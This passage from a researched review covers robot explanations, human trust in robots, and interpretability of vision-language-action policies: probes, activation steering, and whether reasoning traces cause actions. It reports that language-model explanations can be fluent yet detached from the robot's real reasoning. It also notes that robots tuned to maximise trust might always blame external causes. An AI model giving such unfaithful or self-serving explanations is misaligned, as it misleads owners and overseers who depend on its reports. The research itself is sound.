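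The explanations contained useful advice, unlike an account of why a robot has already done something, and they were always truthful. Chakraborty and colleagues report no evidence that people relied on them too much, and point out that 44% of participants tried values outside the suggested ranges. However, nobody received a false explanation, so someone who obeyed any confident statement would have done well, and the study can't show whether people would have rejected a false one.

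### A robot that talks while it drives

Trials with moving robots have mostly relied on questionnaires too. In *Trust Through Transparency*, Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025) had 30 students and faculty watch a small wheeled robot travel about six metres, with and without explanations. To explain its decisions, the robot spoke a sentence describing its camera view and displayed a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced its vision software. Afterwards, 73% agreed that the explanations had helped them understand the robot's decisions, and 67% agreed that their trust had increased, while 17% said it had not.

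Sotomi and colleagues also give an overall preference score of 76.7%. Their formula counts a neutral answer as half, so 22 people in favour and six neutral give (22 + 3) / 30, or 83.3%. The discrepancy doesn't change the direction of the result, but either figure measures only what people preferred.

The way the robot produced its explanations is more worrying, because the language model that wrote them received nothing from the software that planned the route. It received a caption of the camera image and a summary of the heat map, with instructions to begin with "I see" and end with a "random suitable rerouting phrase". The explanation might still have matched the route, because both depended on the same scene, but the model could not check this. Most viewers nonetheless felt that the explanation helped them understand the robot's decisions.

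The explanation software was also slow, taking about 20 seconds on average to display a sentence after it was started, and 51 seconds at the slowest. A whole autonomous run with explanations took 22.6 seconds, so an explanation could describe an obstacle the robot had already passed. Sotomi and colleagues attribute part of the delay to the robot's small computer and expect better hardware to bring it below five seconds, which would still be too long for explaining a reach towards a cup.

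### A guide dog that announces its turns

Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, tested a system whose explanations had a closer connection to its plan. Their robot was a four-legged Unitree Go2 with a harness, which led people down a hallway past chairs and pedestrians. Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. A language model turned the robot's data into phrases of no more than eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right". Each participant tried three versions:

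| Information given to the language model | Interval between explanations | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and planned route | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles over a longer period and planned route | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

People were significantly more satisfied with the second version than with the third. They also trusted it more, 3.81 against 3.49, but that difference was not significant once Young and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The third version differed in both how much camera history it used and how often it spoke, so either could have caused the drop. Many sighted participants may have found the third version too talkative. A full-length phrase of eight words takes about three seconds at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, so one every two seconds would leave no silence.

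Every version of the robot that participants rated gave explanations, so the trial compares explanations with each other and can't show that any of them is better than none. Participants also did not predict the robot's next move. Young and colleagues emphasise the correlation of 0.949 between satisfaction and trust, which means the two shared about 90% of their variation. Good explanations may produce trust, but people answered both sets of questions after each walk, so the scores could just as well reflect one general impression of the robot.

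Both blind or visually impaired participants trusted the robot partly because it sounded confident, and one said that "it wasn't guessing". Yet in the two versions that used the route, it sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. It also failed to detect walls and support beams, and some participants had minor collisions. The robot's definite tone came from a language model writing short phrases and was no evidence of how reliable the camera and map were, but someone who can't see the hallway has little else to judge by. One sighted participant noticed that the robot's words didn't match its movement and was understandably less satisfied.

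Questionnaires may also miss changes in trust. *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) measured trust through behaviour by giving people a second task to do while they supervised a robot. An explanation made a difference at first, but after several trials people trusted the robot equally whether or not they had received one. Their survey answers did not show how their trust had changed. If this is typical, a short trial with a questionnaire may overstate how long the effect of an explanation lasts and misjudge its size.

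### Refusing with a reason

A robot may also have to explain why it won't do what somebody asks. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting computer game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help the player with a fire because it was helping someone leave the building, out of the player's sight. Half the players received the message "I'm busy," and the other half read that the robot couldn't come yet because it had to help someone evacuate first. Either way, it returned after 30 seconds.

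Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game:

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Refusal with a reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving players a reason for the refusal hardly softened their first reaction, but their trust then returned almost to its earlier level. At the end, the difference in trust between these players and those given no reason was statistically significant. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to a refusal and weigh the reason afterwards. Players given a reason also rated the robot's integrity and teamwork higher after the game than before it, while the other group rated both lower.

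The explanation looks less effective on a longer trust questionnaire that players filled in before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.35 points in the group that read "I'm busy" and by 5.79 in the group that received a reason. The difference of about half a point is hardly a benefit, though Webb and colleagues take the result as further evidence for the explanation because only the first fall was statistically significant. "I'm busy" was also curt as well as uninformative, so politeness may account for some of the recovery. Testing a polite refusal with no reason would show how much came from the reason.

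In the game, the robot was right to refuse and gave a true reason, so players who regained their trust in it were judging it correctly. A robot that gave the same reason falsely might well have regained their trust too. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot deviated from a person's directions and then gave one of several explanations. Trust recovered best when the robot blamed something external and worst when it admitted a failure of integrity. A company that tuned its robot's explanations to maximise trust could therefore end up with a robot that always blames external causes, even when it is at fault.

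An explained refusal could be useful in a humanoid. If the owner says "stop" while the robot is mid-step with a full pot, it might need to put its foot down first and could say so. She can check that reason to some extent because she can see the foot and the pot, but she couldn't check a claim that the robot can't come because somebody in another room needs help.

### Following a guide that has already failed

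People sometimes rely on a robot even when they have good reason not to. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had participants watch a robot perform an ordinary guiding task, then staged a fire with alarms and artificial smoke. All 26 participants chose to follow the robot's directions, although half had just seen it guide people badly. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) adds that some participants still followed the robot after the researchers had told them it had broken down.

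The result is striking because Robinette and colleagues measured what people did, but only 13 people had seen the robot fail. If one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, all 13 people in a group would still follow it about one time in 18. The experiment therefore shows that most people will follow, but not that nearly everyone will.

Smaller follow-up tests address another objection, that following a robot that has failed before is not necessarily a mistake, since it may be right this time. In one, the robot directed people to a dark room with no visible exit, and most did not leave by the safe way they had come in. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, only an error during the emergency itself persuaded some people not to follow the robot. Even then, others followed it, in some cases towards a room blocked by furniture.

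This might overstate the problem. The participants included young university students, who may trust technology more than other people do. They may have guessed that the fire wasn't real, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to finish the experiment. In a real evacuation, they would probably also be with other people. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that people tend to form crowds and follow them, so a robot would have to compete with the crowd's influence. The same paper reports that some researchers find that a robot's performance determines how much people trust it, while others find that people quickly come to trust automated systems too much.

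An owner in her own kitchen can check what a robot is doing and step in more easily than someone evacuating a smoky building. She knows whether there is coffee in the cup, and she can reach out and take it. Her situation is more like the evacuee's when the robot reports something she can't see, such as that it has turned off the stove. Human-like faces, speech and politeness also tend to increase trust, according to *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, so people may defer more to a humanoid than to a plain wheeled machine running the same software.

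Explanations could make this worse. In another experiment by Robinette and colleagues, which Webb and colleagues describe, the timing of a robot's attempt to repair trust affected how many people followed it out of a building in a simulated emergency. A well-timed apology or reason can persuade people to trust a robot again after it has failed them, which is useful if the robot has recovered but dangerous otherwise. The follow-up tests suggest that the timing of a warning matters too. Hearing the robot say "I can't tell whether this is empty" before its hand closes will probably help people more than a note in the manual that it misjudges dark mugs.

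### Why a good reason is hard to give

Even a robot that speaks fluently has little time to explain a movement. A reach lasts a second or two, less than it takes to say eight words, so a spoken explanation has to start before the arm moves if the owner is to act on it. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, warn that long explanations from language models can disrupt an interaction, especially in a group.

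Listeners also need different explanations. In the guide-dog trial, one visually impaired participant found exact distances hard to picture and preferred "near" or "coming up", while a blindfolded participant said numbers helped them anticipate the robot's next move. The two visually impaired participants also didn't report being overloaded by the frequent announcements that bothered sighted participants. With only two such participants, this is only weak evidence, but it shows the danger of testing designs for blind people on blindfolded sighted people. Mazzola and colleagues recommend simple explanations for users and fuller ones for developers, adjusted to the situation. To do that well, a robot would need to estimate what its listener already knows, which is also what makes model reconciliation hard.

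A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any movement after the fact, as Sotomi and colleagues' prompt shows. Mazzola and colleagues point out that such explanations may be convincing even when they contain invented details or do not reflect the robot's reasoning. A fluent but false explanation, like a spot of light on the wrong object, can be worse than no explanation, because the owner may stop watching the arm.

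Even a robot that reports accurately might have no short reason to give. The bottle-opening robot could display "push, then twist" because its grammar contained those steps. A VLA might reach for the left cup because of the cup's position, its colour, the wording of the instruction and thousands of training examples that happened to begin on the left. A complete account would be useless to the owner, and any explanation short enough to be useful has to omit most of these causes. The best designers can do is keep whatever would help her predict the next action or decide whether to stop it.

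### Giving the answer somebody asked for

Supporters of explanation can reply that these objections mostly apply to giving everyone the same long account. A *layered* explanation starts with a few words and offers more detail to those who want it. The robot could say "Taking the cup", then add "It looks empty" if the owner asks, and show her the camera image if she doubts that. Bauer and colleagues cite work by Kerzel and colleagues in which several levels of explanation improved people's comprehension and the interaction. This result is encouraging, but the work is among the eight studies in which nobody checked the explanations against the robot's internal reasoning. The bottle experiment gives layering some indirect support. Viewers who saw only the plan predicted as well as those who also saw the forces, so the first layer can probably be quite brief.

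An *on-demand* explanation, given only when somebody asks, avoids the constant talk that sighted participants disliked in the guide dog. In Sotomi and colleagues' system, very long delays were also less common when explanations were triggered by hand than when the system produced them every 25 seconds. But people ask only when they suspect something is wrong, so the participants who followed the evacuation robot towards a dark room might never have asked it why. A robot should therefore volunteer an explanation when its estimate is uncertain or a mistake would be serious, and otherwise wait for a question.

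A *contrastive* explanation answers a question such as "Why this cup and not that one?" It can be very short because it needs to mention only the difference between the two. From the answer "That one is full", the owner would learn what the robot has registered about both cups, and she could correct it at once if it had mixed them up. Planning researchers can already compute such answers, but none of the trials above tested whether they help lay users more than ordinary explanations. The main arguments for them are that they are short and closely match the question.

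A learned policy has no alternative plan to look up, but software could run it again on an altered image. If the robot reaches for the left cup, the software could remove that cup from the image and check where the arm would go, or swap the colours of the two cups and check whether the choice changes. The robot might then say, "I'd still take the left one if it were blue." This explanation describes what the policy would do, without relying on a language model to guess a motive.

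An edited image may look unlike anything in the policy's training data, so the policy's output may not show what it would do with real cups. A single edit also tests only one feature. The software would need eight runs, one for each combination, to separate the effects of colour, position and fullness, and there may not be time for them before the hand reaches a cup. Still, the owner can check this kind of answer herself by swapping the cups and watching where the hand goes.

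## Measurements of goals inside a robot's neural network

Editing the camera image tests a policy from the outside, by changing its input and watching where the arm goes. Engineers, unlike lay users, can also use software to record or replace the activations (the numbers a layer outputs) at any layer of the policy's neural network while the robot moves. Nearly all the experiments below used robot arms, real or simulated.

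### Recording, splitting and overwriting activations

The simplest tool is a *linear probe*. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a policy's activations reveal which of two cups the arm will go to. She records the activations during many reaches, notes where each reach ended, and fits a formula:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations at one layer. She chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the score is positive for the left cup and negative for the right one. She then tests the formula on reaches she didn't use for fitting, because a layer may have a thousand activations or more, and that many weights can fit a small set of recordings by luck. If the probe also works on new reaches, the layer contains information about the target, though the rest of the network may not use it.

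A probe finds only what the engineer thought of looking for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead splits activations into parts, called features, without being told what the parts should mean. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 of these on the activations of five VLAs. Each one learns a matrix W and a vector b such that:

z = the 64 largest values of W(h − b), with all others set to zero

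h ≈ Wᵀz + b

For a layer with 1,024 activations, z has at least 4,096 entries, one per feature, but the autoencoder rebuilds each set of activations from only 64 features. Because so few can be active at once, each feature tends to represent something fairly specific. To label the features, Grant and colleagues looked for those that were stronger in tasks involving a concept than in other tasks.

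An autoencoder can account for most of the variation in a network's activations and still lose information the robot needs. When they averaged the activations over the 50 steps of a movement before training, the autoencoder for one VLA still accounted for more than 95% of the variation. But when they fed its reconstruction back into the policy, the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing. Deleting a single labelled feature also often does nothing. Depending on the model, it had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task that they tried, so a robot could still take a cup after an engineer deleted its "cup" feature.

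To find out whether information governs behaviour, engineers have to change it. In *activation injection*, they record the activations during one task, A, and write them over the activations at the same layers while the robot attempts another task, B:

activations in B at time t ← activations in A at time t

The camera image and the instruction still belong to B. If the arm stops doing B, the overwritten activations helped produce B. Changing behaviour in this way while a policy runs is one form of *steering*. Another is editing the text that some policies write before acting, which needs separate tests.

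### Turning up "slow"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered VLAs through single neurons. In the type of layer they studied, the output is a weighted sum:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each *a* is the activation of one neuron and changes with the input. Each *v* is a fixed list of numbers for that neuron. These lists have the same form as the network's final output, which scores every word in its vocabulary, so researchers can calculate which words a neuron makes more likely. One neuron made "low", "lower" and "lows" more likely, and another did the same for "tough" and "strength". Häon and colleagues sampled neurons from a VLA and from the vision-language model underneath it, and found recognisable patterns about equally often in both. The word patterns remained after training, although the VLA outputs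 only movements.

They then picked groups of neurons by their words and clamped them, which means holding their activations at a fixed value α:

new aᵢ = α if neuron i is in the group, and aᵢ otherwise

Raising a neuron's activation from 0.5 to an α of 10 adds 9.5 times that neuron's list of numbers to the layer's output, which the later layers then process.

In simulation, researchers fixed the activations of "fast" or "slow" neurons in OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, while an arm attempted ten long tasks. The hand moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones. The difference was statistically significant in all ten matched comparisons, but its size ranged from almost nothing to very large. Both robots were steered, so the figure doesn't show how far either departed from normal behaviour. It also doesn't show whether either still completed its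 task.

The physical tests used a UR5, an industrial arm, which carried a toy penguin to a basket. Häon and colleagues had trained its policy on demonstrations at three different heights, all with the same instruction. Clamping six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths over ten runs. Clamping "high" neurons or six random neurons left the path much as it was without steering. Adding the word "low" to the instruction had less effect than clamping.

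A test of speed with a toy seal gave the same pattern, with an effect for "slow" and hardly any for "fast". But the arm never actually slowed down, because the researchers computed what every version of the policy would do at each step and carried out only the unsteered action. If the arm had slowed, the policy would soon have received different images from those in the test, and this experiment did not test how it would have responded to them. The "slow" group also included neurons for "safe", which may have contributed to the effect.

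These results are progress towards managing a robot, because the words predicted the direction of the change in at least some cases. But they concern how the arm moves, not what it moves towards. A "slow" control would give the owner more time to save her coffee, but the robot would still reach for it. Häon and colleagues also warn that one group may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's effect can differ between tasks or models.

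### One task's activations during another

Grant and colleagues tested whether a policy moves towards an object or along a remembered path. They started with a VLA that puts a can of soup into a basket on command. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the robot dropped the soup on the floor. Steering a single feature can't explain this failure, because the object was always in roughly the same place during training, so any feature for the object is also a feature for the place. They therefore replaced whole layers of activations.

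They mainly studied π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. It consists of a vision-language model and an *action expert*, a smaller network that generates the movement. They injected activations into the action expert and compared each resulting action with the actions recorded in tasks A and B. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, π0.5 reproduced A's trajectory even though the camera showed B's scene.

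| Model | Actions closer to A's than to B's | Task B still completed |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The percentages in the middle column leave out near-ties, which made up 60% of the steps for X-VLA but only 0.3% for π0.5. Every action counted is closer to one recording or the other, so disruption alone would score about 50%. When Grant and colleagues injected random numbers of the same overall size into π0.5, the arm went wrong without doing A, but 45.5% of 200 episodes still came out closer to A. The averages for GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA are therefore not much better than chance, and GR00T's falls to 6.7% when measured by hand velocity instead.

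SmolVLA's average also combines two very different results. Injection into its action expert gave 78.6%, while injection into its vision-language model gave 25.6% and mostly made the arm stall. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way it interleaves the two networks. However, their intervention was weaker on this model because, for technical reasons, they could replace only part of what each layer passed on. The rest of B's activations went through unchanged, which may account for some of the gap between SmolVLA and π0.5.

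They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a UR10e, a real industrial arm. The two tasks were putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When they injected the block task's activations, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 runs, despite the instruction to move the toy. In the reverse case, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 runs. The arm did the wrong task in none of the 49 runs without injection and in one of the 48 runs with random numbers injected.

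Finally, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording and injected the recorded activations again. In all 50 runs, the arm grasped once and released at the old position. If another block was there, the arm picked it up. Otherwise, the hand closed on nothing.

### A stored movement or a goal

Suppose engineers record the activations in a robot's network while it takes a cup from the left end of a table. They then move the cup 12 centimetres to the right and inject the recorded activations while the policy still receives the current camera image. If the activations encode "take the cup", the network could combine them with the image and send the hand to the cup's new position. If they encode "move the hand to this point and close it", the hand would go to the old position. The UR10e did the equivalent of going to the old position every time, so Grant and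 colleagues describe π0.5 as running a motor program bound to coordinates.

The conclusion is right for the activations they replaced, but those came from layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer network, where hardly any computation remains before the arm's commands. A policy that had a goal about the cup would also have to turn that goal into a movement by its last layers, so overwriting the activations there would send its hand to the wrong place too. On the real arm, Grant and colleagues also reused the random numbers from which π0.5 starts each movement, which made the replay closer to an exact copy. The 99.6% is therefore less surprising. It shows where the network holds the movement, but not what determined it.

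The results without injection support this reading. When Grant and colleagues moved the object and left the activations alone, the UR10e went to the object's new position. The current image could still move that arm's target by 10 to 15 centimetres.

The argument that some policies lack a goal about the object relies more on their ordinary behaviour. Grant and colleagues cite tests in which Zhou and colleagues slightly moved the objects in a simulated benchmark. OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, then never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time. Grant and colleagues also cite Li's finding that π0 links the names of objects to the places where they stood in the demonstrations, so "cup" would mean roughly "the left end of the table" if the cup had always stood there.

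The coordinates might be positions in the workspace or positions relative to the rest of the scene. Grant and colleagues note that moving everything in a simulation together would distinguish between these possibilities, but that they didn't try it.

### An instruction that the activations contain

Grant and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify the type of instruction with more than 99% accuracy from the late layers of every VLA they tested. They also deleted the instruction to measure how much it mattered. Some of their simulated tasks put several possible goals in one scene, so the picture alone doesn't show which goal to pursue. In others, the task is largely clear from the picture.

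| Model | Several goals in one scene: with instruction / without | Task evident from the picture: with instruction / without |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.6% / 5.8% | 91.0% / 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% / 12.0% | 100.0% / 96.0% |
| X-VLA | 94.0% / 10.0% | 100.0% / 60.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 97.0% / 0.0% | 93.0% / 70.0% |

For every model except SmolVLA, the instruction mattered much less when the scene suggested what to do. X-VLA still completed the original task 60% to 90% of the time when the instruction named the wrong object. When told *not* to do the task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 with the normal instruction. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 89.2% to zero without an instruction, even when the scene made the task clear.

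A policy can contain an instruction without following it because the instruction is one of its inputs, and the network carries it along with everything else. A toy policy with two numbers makes this concrete. Let *s* be +1 if the instruction is "take the cup" and −1 if it is "leave the cup". Let *v*, between −1 and +1, measure how much the scene resembles those in which the robot took cups during training. The arm takes the cup if:

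v + 0.1 × s > 0

A probe could recover *s* perfectly, but in a familiar scene with *v* at 0.8, the sum is 0.9 or 0.7, and the robot takes the cup whatever the owner said. The instruction changes what the robot does only when *v* is between −0.1 and 0.1. A display that showed her "instruction understood: leave the cup" would describe the activations correctly but wouldn't help her predict what the arm will do. By the definition used here, *s* is not the robot's intention in the familiar scene because it doesn't determine whether the robot takes the cup.

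A humanoid's planner offers some protection. If it handles "not the cup" by leaving the cup off its list of steps, the VLA never has to process the negation. The danger is greatest when the owner's words go straight to the VLA, or when the planner sends "pick up the bowl" and the scene strongly suggests the cup.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for where language has its effect in the action expert. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways, from substituting a synonym to deleting the whole instruction. They ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on the altered instructions, restored one layer's activations to those from the original instruction, and measured how much the error in the predicted movement changed. A large change means that the layer carries information from the instruction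 that affects the movement. Because this method needs a separate run for each layer, they mostly used a faster estimate and checked it on selected layers.

Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to swapped directions, such as "left" for "right". They reacted much less when an instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. In GR00T N1.7, replacing an object's name with the name of an absent object had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. If this carries over to a kitchen, "take the one on the left" may change a reach more reliably than "take the bowl".

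The evidence is much stronger for GR00T, where the estimate closely matched the direct measurements (a correlation of 0.946). For π0.5 the correlation was close to zero (0.089), and the estimate had the wrong sign for swapped directions. Wulff and Cangelosi also compared every predicted movement with the original demonstration, and no real or simulated robot carried the movements out. They therefore showed that "right" changed the output, but not that it sent the arm to the right.

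Their results conflict less with those of Grant and colleagues than they appear to, because changing a word can alter many activations and shift a movement slightly without causing the task to fail. In the toy policy, *s* always changes the sum but seldom changes what the arm does.

### Editing the choice of object

To save the coffee, an engineer would want to change which object the arm goes to. Grant and colleagues found a better place to do this in the vision-language model than in the last layers, where a replacement brings in a whole movement. They deleted the instruction and edited the activations at the positions where its words would have been. In four of five VLAs, this restored the behaviour for the intended task, while random edits and edits taken from other tasks did not. The method had no effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language pathway.

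Grant and colleagues also describe two experiments on real arms. Swann and colleagues changed which object π0.5 chose by adjusting features from a sparse autoencoder, again with no instruction. Buurmeijer and colleagues used linear probes and made the smallest change to the activations that would bring a probe's score to a chosen value. With a single probe, that change is:

change in h = (target score − current score) × w / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

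Suppose there are only two activations, their weights are 3 and 4, and the engineer wants to raise the score from 2 to 7. The change is then 5 × (3, 4) / 25, or 0.6 for the first activation and 0.8 for the second. Adding these raises the score by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Keeping the change small should leave most of the policy's other behaviour intact. Such edits changed both how π0.5 grasped and which object it took.

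These results are the most promising for managing a robot from the inside, because the edits change a goal and leave the policy to work out the movement. But supplying a goal when the instruction is missing is easier than overriding an instruction such as "clear the table". Engineers also have to prepare the edit in advance. An engineer who already has a probe for "cup or bowl" can act within one chunk of movement, but collecting the recordings needed to build one would take too long to stop the robot from putting the coffee in the sink.

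Engineers can instead use what they find inside a policy to retrain it. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) started from 20 demonstrations of a task on a Franka robot arm. They scored each of the 144 attention heads in the model π0 by how well its activations predicted the demonstrated actions. Attention heads are the components that combine information from different parts of the input. The researchers then retrained only the 20 best heads and their associated layers, which raised the model's success at placing a marker in a mug to 80%, compared with 75% for a standard method that adjusts all the heads. Success was only 15% when they chose 20 heads by a different method. Retraining took about three hours, so it could correct a robot's habits within a day but couldn't correct a movement already under way.

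### The vectors that drive a humanoid's body

All these arms receive commands that an engineer can interpret directly, such as a change in the hand's position. In several recent humanoids, the policy instead outputs a learned vector that only the whole-body controller can use. For example, VioLA, the G1 policy of Albaba and colleagues, outputs 128 numbers. To create this code, one encoder compresses a short stretch of recorded human or robot motion into the numbers for the body, and another does the same for the hands. No single number stands for "left arm" or "cup", and a user who saw all 128 on a screen would learn nothing from them.

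Albaba and colleagues grouped vectors that produce nearly the same movement and counted the groups that the G1 used in each task. For its body, the robot used about 20 groups while standing still, 60 while turning a chair and 182 while walking. That is few enough that a person could name many of them, with names such as "lean forward" or "close the hand". But the names would describe movements rather than goals, because the robot would lean and close its hand the same way for a bowl or a cup.

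In *Before the Body Moves*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2026) call their command, a vector of 64 numbers, a "joint intent". Their system, DAJI, generates these vectors from an instruction, and a controller combines each one with the robot's current posture to produce joint commands. A person shifts weight onto one foot before lifting the other. Jia and colleagues wanted the vector to prepare the robot's body in the same way, so they trained it on descriptions of the movement that covered its past, its present and a few moments of its future.

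A probe confirmed that the vector had come to contain information about upcoming motion, scoring 0.393 against 0.047 for a version trained without the future moments. The full version also succeeded in 87% of minute-long runs, compared with 10% for the other version. This is useful evidence because the same change in training altered both what the vector contained and what the robot did. But the name "joint intent" could lead a user to expect too much. The vector covers the next movement of the body, and Jia and colleagues state that DAJI doesn't model objects at all. If told to pick up a cup, the robot would make the motion whether or not there was a cup on the table.

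Researchers have measured much less on physical humanoids than on robot arms. On the real G1, Albaba and colleagues measured how often tasks succeeded, how many groups of vectors each task used, how long a prediction took, and how smoothly one chunk followed another. In their main experiments, they did not decode which object the robot would take or overwrite activations to make it take a different one. Jia and colleagues ran DAJI on a physical humanoid but report only qualitative results from it. Their success rates come from simulation.

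VioLA's behaviour provides some indirect evidence that its instructions matter. In 30 of 30 trials, the G1 stood still, raised an arm, bent down, walked, sat or stood up on request. A single view of a laboratory can't indicate all of these actions, so the instructions presumably determined at least some of them. It is less clear that naming a bowl instead of a cup would change what the robot does, because VioLA is built on GR00T N1.7, in which changing the named object had little effect. Albaba and colleagues trained that model much further on different data, so only a new test could show whether the weakness remains.

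Injection might also give different results on a humanoid. A UR10e is bolted down, so the same sequence of commands from the same starting pose always takes the hand to the same point in the room. VioLA's whole-body controller adjusts each body command to the robot's current posture, and its training targets depend on which way the robot is facing. If engineers replayed a recorded reach with the G1 standing 12 centimetres further left, the hand would probably end up about 12 centimetres further left too, because the stored movement would be relative to the robot's body. Replay could also be dangerous if a command recorded with both feet on the floor arrived in mid-step. Such experiments should begin in simulation or with the robot in a harness.

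The owner would still need to learn the decoded goal in time to correct the robot. DAJI generates its vectors in chunks of 0.3 seconds, so even a perfect translation of the current chunk would be out of date before she could say "not the cup". Activations in the vision-language model may reveal the goal earlier, but not reliably. In π0.5, a classifier identified the goal from these activations 76.4% of the time, compared with 62.6% from those in the action expert. A light that used the more accurate classifier to point to the robot's next object would be wrong almost one time in four.

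## Tests of whether a robot's written reasoning governs its actions

Engineers need a probe to find a goal in a policy's activations, but some policies write a plan in ordinary words before the robot moves. This text is called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought. Before taking the coffee, such a robot might write, "The plates are in the sink. The cup on the right is empty. Pick up the cup." The owner could read this without any training. If she could also edit it, she might change "empty" to "half full" and expect the robot to leave the cup alone.

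Whether that works depends on how the policy uses the text. A VLA of this kind produces words first and movements second, and the words it has written become part of the input from which it computes the movement:

P(text, action | image, instruction) = P(text | image, instruction) × P(action | text, image, instruction)

The last factor contains the text, the image and the instruction, so a policy could compute the movement from the image and instruction alone. Someone watching the robot clear a table would see sensible sentences followed by sensible movements whether or not the policy used the text.

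Researchers therefore have to test separately whether the text is true of the scene, whether it causes the action (so that different text would produce a different movement), and whether correcting the text corrects the action. After an edit, an arm might grip the cup differently but still carry it to the sink, in which case the text affects the action without giving the owner useful control. *Faithfulness*, the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the action, concerns only the causal test. If a robot takes a full cup because it wrongly wrote "empty", its stated reason is faithful even though it is false.

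The tests of written reasoning below used a physical robot arm, simulated arms and driving systems, but no humanoid.

### Correcting a robot by rewriting its text

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues presented an early version of the idea in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024). They trained OpenVLA to write six items before each movement: the task in its own words, a plan, the current step of the plan, a direction such as "move left", the position of the gripper in the image, and the name and position of every object. For training text, they used other models to annotate existing recordings of a WidowX robot arm. A Gemini model wrote the plans to fit movements the arm had already made. The policy thus learned which text goes with which movement, but it could have learned this without making its movements depend on the text.

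Writing out its reasoning raised the arm's success rate from 44% to 66% with the usual camera view, and from 30% to 64% with an unfamiliar one. A version that wrote only about the steps of the task, without directions or positions, reached 48% with both views. The text also helped people diagnose failures. When the robot failed to pick up a screwdriver, its text showed that it had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues warn that a policy could write one plan and carry out another, although in their experience the text and the actions often correlated strongly. That correlation doesn't show that the text governs the actions, because a single error in the robot's vision could produce both the wrong label and the wrong reach.

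The correction experiment in "Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" gives better evidence. It used three of the hardest tasks, on which the policy succeeded only 32% of the time, and let a person interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning trace to fit the remark, and the robot used the new text for its next five steps. Success rose to 80%. Two policies without reasoning traces received similar remarks through their instructions and gained less, so the improvement didn't come only from a person's help. However, the person knew the right answer and chose when to interrupt. An interruption with an irrelevant rewrite would have shown how much of the gain came from the content of the new text.

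Writing out its reasoning also slowed the robot, because each step required about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of seven. Keeping the plan unchanged for five steps made the policy 24% faster without reducing success.

### When the instruction and the text disagree

In Zawalski and colleagues' experiment, the instruction was always correct. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction and the reasoning trace separately to find out how much each affects the robot's actions. They used the policy DeepThinkVLA, which writes new reasoning before every chunk of ten movements. According to *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), its developers first trained it on demonstrations with written reasoning and then rewarded it for successful outcomes, partly to make its actions depend on the reasoning.

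The tests took place in LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks for a robot arm at one table. Because the scene is the same for all ten, the camera image doesn't show which task to do. Trinh and colleagues introduced errors by exchanging object names, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 episodes in each of four conditions:

| Instruction | Reasoning trace | Success |
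|---|---|---|
| Right | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Right | The policy's own, with object names exchanged | 76.5% |
| Wrong | The policy's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Written by the policy from the right instruction | 59.3% |

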